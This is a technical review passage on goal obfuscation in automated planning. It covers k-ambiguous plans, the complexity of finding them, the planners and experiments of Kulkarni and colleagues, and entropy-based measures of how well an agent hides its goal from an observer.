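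To find a privacy-preserving plan, Keren and colleagues have a planner guide two imaginary agents at once, one heading for the true goal and the other for a decoy. Each agent must declare the signal its actions produce. The two get a slight discount for declaring matching signals together, but once either has declared a signal separately, they can no longer declare together. The optimal solution therefore keeps them indistinguishable for as long as possible, and the discount is too small to move either agent off its optimal route. The planner repeats this for every decoy, and the real agent follows the plan that stays ambiguous longest. If several plans tie, the agent can follow any of them, because they all leave it equally far from its goal when the ambiguity ends.

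Keren and colleagues proved that giving the observer finer sensors can never increase worst-case distinctiveness, and their experiments show how much coarser sensors can increase it. In a set of 20 package-delivery problems, an agent in full view could take an average of one step before it had to reveal its goal. Hiding all loading and unloading increased the average to 1.2 steps, and it stayed at 1.2 when the observer learned only which truck, plane or package each of the other actions involved. But when the observer learned only the type of action, such as "drive" or "fly", the average rose to 13. On 34 navigation grids, merging cells into groups of four had much less effect, increasing the average from 2.8 steps to 3.09.

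Chakraborti and colleagues treat such plans as the case *k* = 2. They are right about the number of goals, but the two measures differ in other ways. On the fully observed grid, going up first is the best privacy-preserving plan for a robot heading to A, but it is not 2-ambiguous because the ambiguity ends before the plan does. A plan can also be 2-ambiguous at the end but too wasteful to be legal under Keren and colleagues' definition, as with the twelve-action blocks plan in the previous section.

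Newer programs can consider many plans for each goal. Pozanco and colleagues use a planner that returns every plan without loops whose cost is within a chosen multiple of the minimum. This test is stricter than reachability but looser than optimality. If the multiple is 1.5, all three goals remain plausible after the robot's first move to the left, because it could still reach B at a total cost of 6, where the limit is 6, and C at a total cost of 8, where the limit is 9. After its second move to the left, only A remains. For small problems, an observer could also use such a list of plans to add up the probabilities that Ramírez and Geffner left out.

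Pozanco and colleagues use their program to redesign environments so that goals become easier or harder to recognise. On the grid with two goals, they remove only the move from the start to the cell above it. The robot must now turn left or right at once, which reveals its goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness is zero. But if B is also a possible goal and all the other cells are open, the same change makes the goal harder to recognise. A robot heading for B must now step sideways too. It can go left and then up four cells, and only its sixth move, left or right, shows whether it is heading for A or B. This raises the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 5.

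### Observers who expect efficiency

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of observer. One knows every plan the agent could carry out, and gives a goal a value of 1 if any plan for it fits the observations and 0 otherwise. Kulkarni and colleagues assume this kind. The other expects the agent to be rational and gives each goal a probability based on what a plan for it should cost. Keren and colleagues assume this kind, as do Masters and Sardina.

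A k-ambiguous plan can leave the two observers with different sets of plausible goals. In the previous section's port with three colours of crate, the managers receive an unidentified crate and then load one, which leaves red, blue and green as possible goals. If efficiency is measured by the number of actions, getting a red crate aboard takes one action, because a red crate is already in port, and getting a blue or green one aboard takes two. An observer who expects the managers to be efficient will conclude that they would not have waited for a delivery if they had wanted red. This observer rules out red, the true goal, and keeps blue and green, which pass the optimality test.

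Suppose she uses probabilities instead. Red has an extra cost of 1, and blue and green have none. With β = 1 and equal priors, her posterior for red is 1 / (1 + 2*e*), or about 16 percent, against 42 percent for each of the others. Like the first observer of the two-crate port, she favours the wrong crates.

An observer who assumes that agents stop when they reach their goals can make an even worse mistake. In the blocks example with the coarser sensor, the true goal is A on B, and the decoys are B on C and D on C. She rules out B on C because it is true at the start, so an agent with that goal would have done nothing. She rules out A on B because the arm could have achieved it only with its sixth action, and it then took six more. That leaves D on C, which the arm could have achieved with its last action. The plan is 3-ambiguous by Kulkarni and colleagues' definition, but this observer is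 certain of a goal that the agent does not have. If she applied the optimality test instead, she would rule out all three goals, because an optimal plan for any of them has fewer than twelve actions.

An agent that isn't trying to hide anything can also mislead an observer, because an inefficient route can rule out its true goal. Ramírez and Geffner describe a "noisy walk" on an 11 × 11 grid with six possible destinations, in which the agent reaches its goal but not by the shortest route. By the end, none of the six passes the optimality test. Their posterior works better, but three wrong destinations are the most probable at first, two destinations lead after step 7, and the true one becomes clearly the most probable only after step 11.

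An agent that knows it is being watched may have a good reason not to take the shortest route. Ang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* that an attacker should weigh the length of a route against the risk of early discovery, and that the observer should expect this. They model the situation as a game in which the attacker moves one step at a time while the observer chooses which target to protect. The attacker incurs a penalty for each step, which is larger if the observer is protecting the target the attacker is heading for. To make the game solvable, they restrict both players to strategies that depend on the attacker's current position and not on the route it took. It is an open question whether this restriction leaves either player worse off.

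On the grid, an observer who expected concealment would keep roughly the same probabilities after seeing the robot go up, since a robot heading for any of the three goals might do that. The observer who thinks the robot chooses at random among the shortest routes would by then be 88 percent sure of B.

Two plans with the same value of *k* may leave different goals possible. Chakraborti and colleagues give an example on a grid with three goals, where the observer can't see what the agent does in the first row. Both plans in the example are 2-ambiguous, but if the observer assumes that the agent is rational, one leaves all three goals possible and the other leaves only G₂ and G₃. The label is correct for both plans because *k* is a minimum, but it doesn't show that the first hides more.

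The difference matters most if the observer can run the agent's own planning program. She could rerun it with each remaining goal as the true one and rule out any goal that produced signals different from those she received. Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan *secure* if the program would have produced the same signals for every goal the plan leaves possible. In their example, only the plan that leaves all three goals possible is secure. The other plan is 2-ambiguous only while the observer does not know how the agent chose it.

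### Wrong maps and missing goals

So far, the observers have known what the agent can do and what each action costs. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner extend their method to agents whose actions have uncertain results and who see only part of their surroundings, but they still assume that the agent and the observer share a model of the world, apart from the true goal. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, work on cooperative agents often considers observers with a mistaken model, but the work they survey on hiding goals considers only differences in what the observer can see or compute.

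A small mistake about the world can mislead the observer. Suppose the robot's first move up from the start is blocked and the observer doesn't know. A robot heading for B has to step sideways, and it happens to step left. On her map, only A passes the optimality test, with a posterior of 0.79. On a correct map, A and B would both pass, with a posterior of 0.47 each. She therefore favours the wrong goal, although the robot took a shortest route and did not try to deceive her.

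The observer may also have left the true goal off her list, which the definition of a k-ambiguous plan does not allow for. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent can still make its aim clear if some goal on the list corresponds to its true one. For example, an observer who lists only airport terminals can still learn something about a traveller heading for a particular gate.

If the observer's list omits the true goal, the readings differ in whether they reveal the mistake. Suppose she lists only B and C, and the robot goes left first on its way to A. After one move, neither goal passes the optimality test, so she can infer that either the list is incomplete or the robot is not taking a shortest route. But B and C have the same cost difference, and their probabilities must add up to one, so her posterior stays at one half for each. If the robot goes up first, both goals pass the optimality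 test for four moves and fail at the fifth. Her posterior stays at one half for each all the way to A.

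## How hard k-ambiguous plans are to find

To find a k-ambiguous plan, a planner has to track both the real state of the world and the observer's belief state. The belief state is harder to track because it has many more possible values. With *f* facts there are up to 2^*f* states and, since a belief state is a set of states, up to 2^(2^*f*) belief states. Ten facts give up to 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ belief states.

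Kulkarni and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is *EXPSPACE-complete*. This means that a computer can decide it using memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description, and that it is among the hardest problems solvable within that limit. But their theorem covers both legible and ambiguous plans, and its proof depends on the legible ones. Finding an ambiguous plan is easier.

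### The published theorem

Exponential memory is enough because a plan never needs to repeat a combination of real state and belief state. If a plan does repeat one, the planner can cut the steps between the two occurrences. This limits the plan to roughly 2^(2^*f*) actions. A program could guess the actions one by one, storing only the current combination and a step count, each of which takes a little over 2^*f* bits. By Savitch's theorem (1970), a program that doesn't guess needs at most about the square of that memory, which is still exponential.

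To show that the problem can need this much memory, Kulkarni and colleagues start from one already known to be as hard, planning without observations. In that problem, the agent itself doesn't know which of several initial states it is in and can't sense anything as it goes, so it needs a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from all of them. For example, a robot might be in any cell of a dark corridor five cells long. It can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Four steps left will take it to the left end from any cell. Larger puzzles of this kind can be extremely hard. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) showed that any computation using exponential memory can be encoded as a planning problem without observations.

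Kulkarni and colleagues turn such a puzzle into a problem about an observer. In the corridor, she doesn't know where the robot started, and her two candidate goals are "at the left end" and "not at the left end". The robot has to reach the left end and leave her with that as the only possible goal. Every state satisfies one goal or the other, so if "not at the left end" is no longer possible, every state in her belief state has the robot at the left end. The robot's plan therefore works from every cell where it might have started.

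The published reduction needs a small repair because it gives the observer no signals. An observer in this framework doesn't know what the agent did, so after four steps without a signal she would have to allow for steps to the right, and the robot could be anywhere. If each kind of step has its own signal, she knows what the robot did but not where it began, which is the uncertainty the robot had in the original puzzle. The actions also need to change, because stepping left has different effects in different cells, whereas an action in the framework always has the same effects. Two actions with the same signal, moving left and bumping into the wall, can replace it. More complicated actions can be split in the same way, and the theorem then holds.

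The reduction works only because the plan must leave *at most* one goal possible. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the plan as both 1-ambiguous and 1-legible, but every plan that reaches its goal is 1-ambiguous, so the first label adds nothing. If the robot only had to leave *at least* one goal possible, it could walk from its real cell to the left end, whatever the observer thought. So the theorem shows that legible plans can be extremely hard to find, but it doesn't show this for ambiguous plans.

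### Ambiguous plans on their own

The difficulty of finding ambiguous plans follows from the definition, although neither version of the paper works it out. A goal remains possible if a single trajectory with the agent's signals ends in a state where it holds. A planner looking for ambiguity therefore needs one such trajectory for each of *k* goals and can ignore the rest of the belief state. It can look for all of them at once:

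1. Choose *k* candidate goals, including the true one, and make a copy of the world for each.
2. Start the true goal's copy in the real initial state, and each other copy in any state that the observer initially thinks possible.
3. At every step, choose an action for each copy. Each action must be possible in its own copy, and all of them must produce the same signal.
4. Stop when every copy satisfies its own goal.

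The actions in the true goal's copy then form a k-ambiguous plan, because the other copies show that *k* − 1 decoy goals fit the same signals. Conversely, every k-ambiguous plan has trajectories that this procedure could follow, so the procedure can't miss a solution.

At the port with three colours of crate, the planner would use three copies. Each copy first receives a crate, which is blue in the copy with the blue goal, green in the copy with the green goal, and any colour in the copy with the red goal. Each copy then loads the crate its goal requires. The planner needs to store only three states, although the observer's final belief state contains five. If loading came first, all three copies would have to load the red crate, and two could never satisfy their goals.

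In general, the planner stores *k* states of *f* facts each. If the same combination of *k* states occurs twice, it can cut the steps in between and the signals will still match, so it never needs more than 2^(*kf*) steps and can count them with about *kf* bits. The problem's description lists every candidate goal, and *k* can't exceed the number of goals, so this takes only polynomial memory. The observation function must also be computable in polynomial memory, as it is when each signal is just the type of action. Savitch's theorem again removes the need for guessing, so the problem belongs to *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

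Deciding whether a k-ambiguous plan exists is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE. When *k* = 1, it is ordinary classical planning, which is known to be PSPACE-complete. Larger values of *k* don't make it easier in general. To see this, take any classical planning problem, add *k* − 1 facts that are true at the start and that no action changes, and make each of them a decoy goal. The decoys always remain possible, so finding a k-ambiguous plan is the same as finding a plan for the original problem. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete for every *k*.

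This shortcut doesn't work for legible plans. One trajectory is enough to show that a goal is still possible, but to show that a goal is no longer possible, the planner has to rule out every trajectory that matches the signals, which may require the whole belief state.

PSPACE-complete problems can still be very hard, and nobody knows a method that solves them all quickly. But the limit on plan length is much lower. With ten facts and *k* = 3, if a k-ambiguous plan exists, there is one with fewer than 2³⁰ actions (about a billion), whereas the limit for the general problem is around 2¹⁰²⁴. The lower complexity also means that an ordinary classical planner could find these plans, if the copies take turns and each has to match the signal produced by the first. Keren and colleagues' planner, which guides two imaginary agents and rewards them for declaring the same signals, is close to this method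 with *k* = 2.

### Searching belief states

Kulkarni and colleagues search through belief states instead. Their planner uses *greedy best-first search*, which keeps a list of situations it could explore and always picks the one that seems closest to a solution. It estimates this distance with a rule of thumb called a *heuristic*.

Planners of this kind save time by never exploring the same state twice, but here that can make them miss the solution. At the port with two crates, loading first and taking the delivery first both end with the red crate aboard and the blue one in port. If the planner reaches this state by loading first, the observer would know the goal. The planner may then skip the other route, which would have left both goals possible, because it leads to a state already explored.

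The planner deals with this by gradually taking more of the observer's belief state into account. Each situation, or *node*, has a label consisting of the real state and some of the other states in the belief state, and the planner treats two nodes as the same only if their labels match. A number Δ sets the size of the label and starts at 1, so the label is at first just the real state. Whenever the planner finds no solution, it increases Δ by 1, up to the total number of states. When Δ is 2, the label for taking the delivery first can include the state with the blue crate aboard, so the planner no longer treats it as the same node as loading first.

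In the 2019 version, each node also stores the full belief state, which the planner needs to check whether it has finished. It stops when the goal it is pursuing holds in the real state and each of the other *k* − 1 goals holds in at least one state in the belief state. In the experiments, the planner found most solutions in the first round, when Δ was 1. In the 2018 version, Kulkarni and colleagues ran only that round. If the plan only has to be ambiguous, a planner that tried every label of up to *k* states would not need to raise Δ above *k*, because one state for each goal is enough.

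The heuristic has two parts:

*h* = *h*(true goal, from the real state) + max *h*(*G*, from the belief state), over the other *k* − 1 goals *G*.

Each part estimates how many more actions a goal would take. Suppose the estimates are exact and the port has three colours of crate. At the start, getting a red crate aboard takes one action and getting a blue or green one aboard takes two, so *h* = 1 + 2 = 3. If the managers receive a crate, every goal is one action away from some state in the belief state, and *h* falls to 2. If they load the red crate first, they use up their one loading and can no longer reach the blue and green goals, so *h* is infinite. The planner therefore chooses to receive a crate first.

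Taking the maximum of the decoys' estimates makes sense because the alternative trajectories run over the same steps, so their estimates shouldn't be added together. But the heuristic considers each goal separately and ignores whether the trajectories can produce matching signals. It can therefore lead the planner towards situations that look promising but don't lead to a solution.

The planner also picks the decoys at random, and if it finds no plan for one set, it tries another. With five candidate goals and *k* = 3, there are six possible pairs of decoys. If all of them fail, the planner can lower *k* until it finds a plan, so a user who asks for three possible goals may get only two.

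### The cost in time and actions

In 2019, Kulkarni and colleagues tested their planner on three standard planning domains. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges four to eight blocks. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Driverlog, drivers walk between trucks and use them to make deliveries. Each domain had 50 random problems, all with five candidate goals. The signals gave only the type of action, such as "stack" or "load truck", not the objects involved. The ambiguous plans had to leave at least three goals possible, and the legible plans at most two. The planner had 20 minutes for each problem.

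| Domain | Time: ambiguous | Time: legible | Time: optimal | Actions: ambiguous | Actions: legible | Actions: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 196.90 s | 213.68 s | 0.99 s | 12.33 | 12.40 | 9.60 |
| Logistics | 206.13 s | 247.90 s | 8.31 s | 28.63 | 27.25 | 23.74 |
| Driverlog | 145.03 s | 186.05 s | 1.54 s | 14.33 | 13.50 | 11.16 |

The "optimal" columns are for the shortest plan to the true goal, found without considering the observer. On average, finding an ambiguous plan took about 200 times as long as finding the optimal one in Blocksworld, 94 times as long in Driverlog and 25 times as long in Logistics. The ambiguous plans themselves were also 21 to 28 percent longer on average.

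The averages understate the search time because they leave out problems that reached the time limit. The searches for ambiguous and legible plans together ran out of time on 8 problems in Blocksworld, 11 in Logistics and 6 in Driverlog, or one problem in six overall. If all eight Blocksworld failures were searches for ambiguous plans, counting each as 20 minutes would raise the average from 197 seconds to about 357.

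The extra length is harder to interpret because greedy search doesn't look for the shortest plan, so some of the actions may be unnecessary. The legible plans were nearly as long as the ambiguous ones, and in Blocksworld very slightly longer, which suggests that hiding the goal isn't the only reason for the extra length. To separate the effect of hiding the goal from that of greedy search, one would need to know the length of the shortest ambiguous plan, or at least of a greedy plan that ignored the observer.

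The 2018 experiments used different problems and code. An ambiguous plan had to leave five goals possible, and the average search took 32 seconds in Blocksworld, 38 in Storage, where a hoist moves crates, and 56 in Gripper, where a robot carries objects between rooms. In Blocksworld and Gripper, the standard deviation was more than twice the average, so a few problems must have taken much longer than the rest. Legible plans took 204 seconds to find in Blocksworld and 383 in Gripper, but only 14 in Storage. Across the two versions, legible plans took longer to find than ambiguous ones in five of six comparisons. This fits the theory, although a result about the worst possible problems is a poor guide to random ones.

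Part of the time in 2019 went on something the definition doesn't require. The planner chose one of the *k* goals at random, searched for a plan that reached it while keeping the others possible, and kept only the signals. It then looked for a plan with the same signals that reached the true goal. This protects the agent from an observer who runs the planner herself. Kulkarni and colleagues timed three versions of the program:

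| Version | Blocksworld | Logistics | Driverlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds ambiguous signals only | 122.70 s | 159.28 s | 112.93 s |
| Then recovers a plan from the belief states | 140.62 s | 181.74 s | 123.02 s |
| Tracks every plan that fits the signals | 196.90 s | 206.13 s | 145.03 s |

The middle version sometimes returns an incorrect plan because it doesn't check that the states it picks form a continuous path. The most thorough version avoids this by storing, at every node, all the plans that fit the signals so far. It took 60 percent longer than the simplest version in Blocksworld and just under 30 percent longer in the other two domains. Storing all these plans is probably unnecessary, because if the planner recorded one preceding state and action for each state in the belief state, it could trace a path back from any state that satisfied the true goal. When the observer is unsure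 of the initial state, the planner also has to check that the path begins at the agent's actual state, or the agent could not carry it out.

All these figures measure the additional time and actions needed to satisfy the definition. Kulkarni and colleagues did not show the signals to people or to a goal-recognition program, so we can't tell from these results whether the plans would have misled anyone.

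### An ally and an adversary

*Signaling Friends*, by Kulkarni and colleagues, extends the planner to agents with both an ally and an adversary. It scores plans as in the example of the truck and the two factories, subtracting the ally's count of possible goals from the adversary's and dividing by *n* − 1. The agent may have to leave its ally less certain of its goal to keep its adversary uncertain.

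One of the two methods tried adapts the search for ambiguous plans so that each node contains the belief states of both observers, the adversary and the ally. The user sets the minimum number of goals that must seem possible to the adversary and the maximum that may seem possible to the ally, and the planner stops when it has met both limits. The ally's limit is a legibility requirement, so one trajectory for each goal isn't enough.

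The other method is an *integer program*, a set of equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. Here each variable is 0 or 1 and represents, for instance, whether the agent performs a certain action at a certain step, or whether an observer thinks a certain state is possible. A commercial solver finds the highest-scoring plan of a given length. The program needs a variable for every state at every step, so this method works only when there are few states.

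The published program is also missing a constraint. It forces a goal to count as possible if some state in the observer's belief state satisfies it, but doesn't stop a goal from counting when none does. Because the solver maximises the adversary's count, it could set every one of her goals to 1 and choose the plan using only the ally's count. Adding an inequality that allows a goal to count only if some state in the belief state satisfies it would correct this. Kulkarni and colleagues calculated the scores in their experiments directly from the belief states, so the omission doesn't make the reported scores wrong. If their code had the same gap, though, the plans might not have been the best available.

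The comparison covered three small domains, with 30 problems in each and three candidate goals per problem. The agent moved around an 8 × 8 grid, pushed a box on a 5 × 5 grid, or collected cans for recycling on a 4 × 4 grid with a limited battery. The integer program had higher average scores than the search in all three domains, but the search was faster and found shorter plans. A planner that ignored both observers was the fastest and had the lowest scores.

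The integer program could not run on Blocksworld, Logistics or Driverlog, so the results for these domains come only from the search. With five candidate goals, its average scores were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. Multiplied by *n* − 1, which is 4, these scores mean that the adversary was left with only about one more possible goal than the ally in the first two domains, and about one and a half more in Driverlog. A score of zero would have been acceptable, because the planner had to leave the adversary at least three possible goals and the ally at most three. Plans designed for only one of the observers did worse, and some left the ally with more possible goals than the adversary.

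### Hiding a destination on a budget

A k-ambiguous plan can be arbitrarily inefficient, but *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, by Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, makes the trade-off between efficiency and secrecy explicit for an agent travelling across a map. The observer either sees exactly where the agent is or doesn't see it at all, depending on its location. As in Masters and Sardina's work, the observer always sees the agent arrive, so the agent can only delay the discovery of its goal.

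Bernardini and colleagues choose a whole set of routes at once, with at least one to every possible destination, and assume that the observer may know the set. The *disclosing distance* of a route is how far the agent still has to go when every route in the set that fits its movements leads to the same place. The cost of a route is its length divided by that of the shortest route to the same destination. They judge a set by its worst route on each measure, and solve two related problems:

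- Find the cheapest set with a disclosing distance of at most λ.
- Find the lowest disclosing distance for a set that costs at most *C*.

The grid from the previous section, with A, B and C in its top row, shows how this works. Here, no route may pass through one destination on the way to another. If the robot always goes up three cells before turning or continuing straight, every route is as short as possible, so the cost is 1. But when it turns left towards A, it reveals its destination with two moves still to go.

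To hide its goal until the last move, the robot can go to (1, 4), between A and B, and then step left or right. It can do the same at (3, 4) for B and C. Routes to A and C still take six moves, but routes to B now take six instead of four, so the cost is 1.5. No set of routes with a lower cost reduces the disclosing distance even to 1, so raising the budget above 1 doesn't help until it reaches 1.5. Bernardini and colleagues saw similar jumps on larger maps, where the cost fell sharply once the permitted distance was large enough for the routes to use lower-cost turning points.

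They proved that two patterns are enough to build an optimal set. If two destinations are close together, the agent can take a single route towards both and turn off near the end, as the robot does at (1, 4). If a destination is isolated, the agent can go near it and then either finish there or continue towards a pair of destinations that are close together. The second pattern can require a long detour, because an agent heading for one of the pair may first have to go near the isolated destination. If no two destinations are close enough together, the disclosing distance cannot fall below a certain value, whatever the budget.

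These patterns make the search quick. For a fixed λ and map size, the upper bound on the running time grows with the cube of the number of destinations. With 12 destinations, the program took less than four minutes on average for a 200 × 200 grid and about six minutes for a map of Denver. It can also handle hidden locations by reducing the map to the visible locations, joined by the shortest hidden routes between them. Hiding a destination takes less travel when more locations are hidden.

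This doesn't make k-ambiguous plans easy to find. Bernardini and colleagues' program receives a map that lists every location, and a 200 × 200 grid has 40,000. A planning problem lists only facts, and the 89 facts in Kulkarni and colleagues' largest Blocksworld problem have more than 10²⁶ combinations. The disclosing distance also requires only two destinations to remain possible. Bernardini and colleagues mention that one could require more, which would be closer to choosing *k*, but they designed their patterns of two and three routes for pairs of destinations.

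### Planning for an observer with probabilities

Other planners model the observer with a posterior instead of a belief state. In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, Miura and Zilberstein describe an agent whose actions may have uncertain results and whose reward depends on what the observer believes. With different rewards, the same planner can make the agent reveal its goal, hide it or suggest a false one. The reward for hiding has to include progress on the task, since otherwise the agent could hide its goal by doing nothing.

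When the observer updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule, Miura and Zilberstein's problem is PSPACE-complete, and it remains NP-hard even if every action has only one possible result. The definition of a k-ambiguous plan also implies PSPACE-completeness, but for a different reason. Miura and Zilberstein's observer sees everything the agent does and is uncertain only about why, so the planner doesn't have to track a set of possible worlds. They point out that their framework doesn't cover observers with a partial view, such as those in Kulkarni and colleagues' work.

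*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends the framework to such observers, for example ones who can't see part of a map. The framework could be used to hide a goal, but to calculate the observer's probabilities, the planner has to assume that she doesn't know the agent may be trying to trick her. Miura and Zilberstein give the example of an agent that heads for *Y* to hide its interest in *X*. An observer who suspects a trick may conclude that the goal is *X*. A planner that only counts the goals left in a belief state doesn't need the assumption that she is unsuspecting, because suspicion doesn't change the belief state.

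## Counting compared with entropy and the odds of guessing

A plan can leave five goals possible while the observer is almost certain of one of them. The count doesn't reflect this because it leaves out probabilities. Two other measures are calculated from her posterior, the probabilities she assigns to the goals after seeing the signals. *Entropy* measures how uncertain she is overall, and *min-entropy* depends only on how likely her best guess is to be right. Either can show that a plan with a high count hides very little. But calculating them requires knowing or assuming what she expected beforehand and how she interprets the signals.

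### Entropy and the number of goals

If the observer gives the candidate goals the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the entropy of her posterior, in bits, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where a goal with probability zero adds nothing. Entropy is zero when she is certain of one goal. Two equally likely goals give 1 bit, three give about 1.58 and four give 2. In the other direction, 2^*H* is the number of equally likely goals that would leave her just as uncertain, and it need not be a whole number.

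Masters and Sardina use entropy to measure dissimulation at each step of a route. Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, so three equally likely destinations would score −1.58 and complete certainty would score 0. An agent that maximised the printed formula would choose the most revealing step available. They presumably meant to include the sign, since they describe the measure as Shannon's entropy.

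Even with the sign, the formula does not depend on which goal is true. On the grid with three destinations, one observer gave the true goal a probability of 79 percent after the robot's first move to the left, and her entropy was 0.96 bits. Another was 88 percent sure of a wrong goal after four moves up, and her entropy was 0.64 bits. The robot had misled only the second observer, yet the first has the higher score. Masters and Sardina measure false belief separately.

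Entropy and the count are related by a simple inequality. If *N* goals have a probability above zero, then

0 ≤ *H* ≤ log₂ *N*.

*H* is the average of log₂(1/*p*ᵢ), with each goal weighted by its probability. An average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, and the average of 1/*p*ᵢ is Σ *p*ᵢ × (1/*p*ᵢ) = *N*. So *H* is at most log₂ *N*, and equals it only when all *N* goals are equally likely.

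An observer with high entropy must therefore be considering many goals, at least three if her entropy is above 1 bit. This gives a minimum for the k-ambiguity count only if she gives no probability to goals that her belief state excludes. The observer who saw the robot stop at A but still gave B and C about 2 percent each had some entropy left, although the count was one.

Many goals guarantee almost no entropy. Suppose the observer gives five goals the probabilities 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The count is five, but the entropy is

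−0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 4 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.32 bits,

which is equivalent to about 1.25 equally likely goals. Moving more probability to the favourite would bring the entropy as close to zero as one liked, and the count would still be five.

At the port with three colours of crate, receiving first leaves a count of three goals in each of the following cases, but the observer's entropy varies. An observer who gave equal weight to the five remaining final states would assign 3/5 to red and 1/5 each to blue and green. Her entropy would be about 1.37 bits, compared with 1.58 for three equally likely goals. If serial numbers on the crates raised the number of final states to six, the same rule would give 1.25 bits. The observer who expected the managers to be efficient assigned 16 percent to red and 42 percent to each of the other colours, so her entropy is 1.47 bits.

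### The best guess

An observer who has to act on a single guess will choose the most probable goal. Tóth, Hornák and Vajda argue in *Measuring Anonymity Revisited* that the largest probability is a better measure than entropy for someone who wants to remain hidden. They were writing about identifying the sender of an anonymous message, but the mathematics is the same for goals.

Min-entropy expresses this probability in bits:

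*H*_min = −log₂ max *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is the average of the values log₂(1/*p*ᵢ), and min-entropy is the smallest of them, so

*H*_min ≤ *H* ≤ log₂ *N*.

Tóth and colleagues proved the left-hand inequality. For example, if no goal has a probability above one quarter, the entropy is at least 2 bits. The reverse doesn't hold, since the entropy can be 2 bits even when the best guess is right half the time. They showed that *m* equally likely candidates have the same entropy as *m*²/4 + 1 candidates of which one has probability one half and the others share the rest equally. Four equally likely goals therefore have the same entropy as five goals with one at 50 percent and the others at 12.5 percent each.

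| Posterior | Count | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally likely goals | Best guess | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 1.58 | 3 | 33% | 1.58 |
| 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3 | 1.37 | 2.59 | 60% | 0.74 |
| 1/4 for each of four | 4 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 2 |
| 1/2, and 1/8 for each of four | 5 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.96, and 0.01 for each of four | 5 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 96% | 0.06 |

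The plan in the fourth row is more deceptive by the count, the plan in the third is more deceptive by the best guess, and the two have the same entropy. Which measure is most useful depends on what the observer can do. In Masters and Sardina's example of the convoy, an enemy with one assassin needs only the most likely destination. With two assassins, she could cover the two most likely destinations, which would give her a 50 percent chance of covering the right one in the third row and 62.5 percent in the fourth. Entropy would matter more to an observer who could keep gathering information until she was certain, because it measures how much information she still lacks.

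All these percentages are the observer's own estimates, which may be wrong.

### Rerunning the planner

An observer who can rerun the agent's planner with each candidate goal may be able to identify the true goal even when the count is high. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a *replay attack*.

Suppose that the port with three colours of crate has both a ramp and a crane, and that the informants report which one the managers use. Either can load any crate, but red crates have wheels, so the ramp is cheaper for them and the crane is cheaper for the others. The managers' planner always returns the cheapest plan that leaves all three goals possible. They therefore receive a crate of the goal colour and load it by the ramp if it is red, or by the crane if it is blue or green. Each of these plans is 3-ambiguous, because a crate of any colour could have been loaded by either method. But when the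 observer hears "loaded by ramp" and reruns the planner for each goal, she finds that only the red goal produces that signal.

In 2018, Kulkarni and colleagues assumed that the observer had no access to the planner, and suggested adding random noise to the planner's heuristic if she did. Noise might make the managers sometimes use the crane for a red crate. But unless it removed the preference for the ramp altogether, an observer who heard "loaded by ramp" would still have reason to think red more likely.

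The 2019 version has a better defence, the random choice of goal described in the previous section. The planner chooses one of the *k* goals as the *decoy true goal*, which may be the real one, and makes a plan for it. The agent then reaches its real goal by a plan with the same signals as the decoy's plan.

At the port, the planner might choose green as the decoy true goal. It would then return the signals "received" and "loaded by crane", and the managers would load a red crate by the crane, at a higher cost than necessary. Whatever colour the managers really want, they now use the ramp a third of the time and the crane two thirds of the time. If the observer hears "loaded by crane" and reruns the planner, she can work out that the decoy true goal was blue or green, but she learns nothing about the real goal.

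The same argument works for any set *K* of *k* goals. For every true goal *G* in the set,

*P*(signals | *G*, *K*) = (1/*k*) Σ *P*(signals | the planner runs with *D*),

where the sum covers every goal *D* in *K*. The right-hand side doesn't depend on *G*, so the signals are equally likely under all *k* goals and can't favour any of them. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that even an observer with unlimited computing power can identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/*k*.

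### Where the 1/*k* claim fails

Signals that are equally likely under every goal do not change the observer's relative odds. If she began by thinking that red was 90 percent likely and blue and green 5 percent each, she still thinks so after seeing the signals. If she is also right about how often the managers ship red crates, a guess of red will succeed nine times in ten, which is more than the claimed maximum of one in three.

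With more candidates, her confidence can even rise. Suppose there are five goals, and the true one has a prior of 90 percent and the others 2.5 percent each. If *k* is 3 and she works out which three goals the planner chose, she can discard the other two, and the probability of the true goal rises to 0.9/0.95, or about 95 percent.

Sreedharan and colleagues repeat the claim in their book but add the condition that the goals are "independent". The condition might be meant to exclude overlapping goals, such as three that all require a red crate on the ship. But independent goals can still have unequal priors, and the figure of 1/*k* requires equal ones.

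Equal priors aren't always enough, because some goals may be easier to combine with others. If no plan exists for the *k* goals the planner chose, it tries a different set, so the final set can reveal something about the true goal. Suppose a red, a blue, a green and a yellow crate are in port, and the managers will load one of them. The red crate fits only the ramp, the green one only the crane and the yellow one only the conveyor belt, while the blue one fits all three. The informants report which of the three the managers used. Every plan is 2-ambiguous, because each way of loading fits the blue crate and one other.

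If the managers want to load the red crate, the only set that works is red and blue, so they always use the ramp. If they want to load the blue crate, the planner is equally likely to pair it with red, green or yellow, so they use the ramp a third of the time. An observer who knows this, starts with equal priors and hears "loaded by ramp" will give red a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75 percent, which is above the intended limit of 50 percent.

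Randomising differently wouldn't help, because the observer could always guess the crate that fits only the method she heard about. She would be right whenever the goal wasn't blue, which is three times in four. The port has a 2-ambiguous plan for every goal, but its managers can't stop a well-informed observer from guessing right more than half the time.

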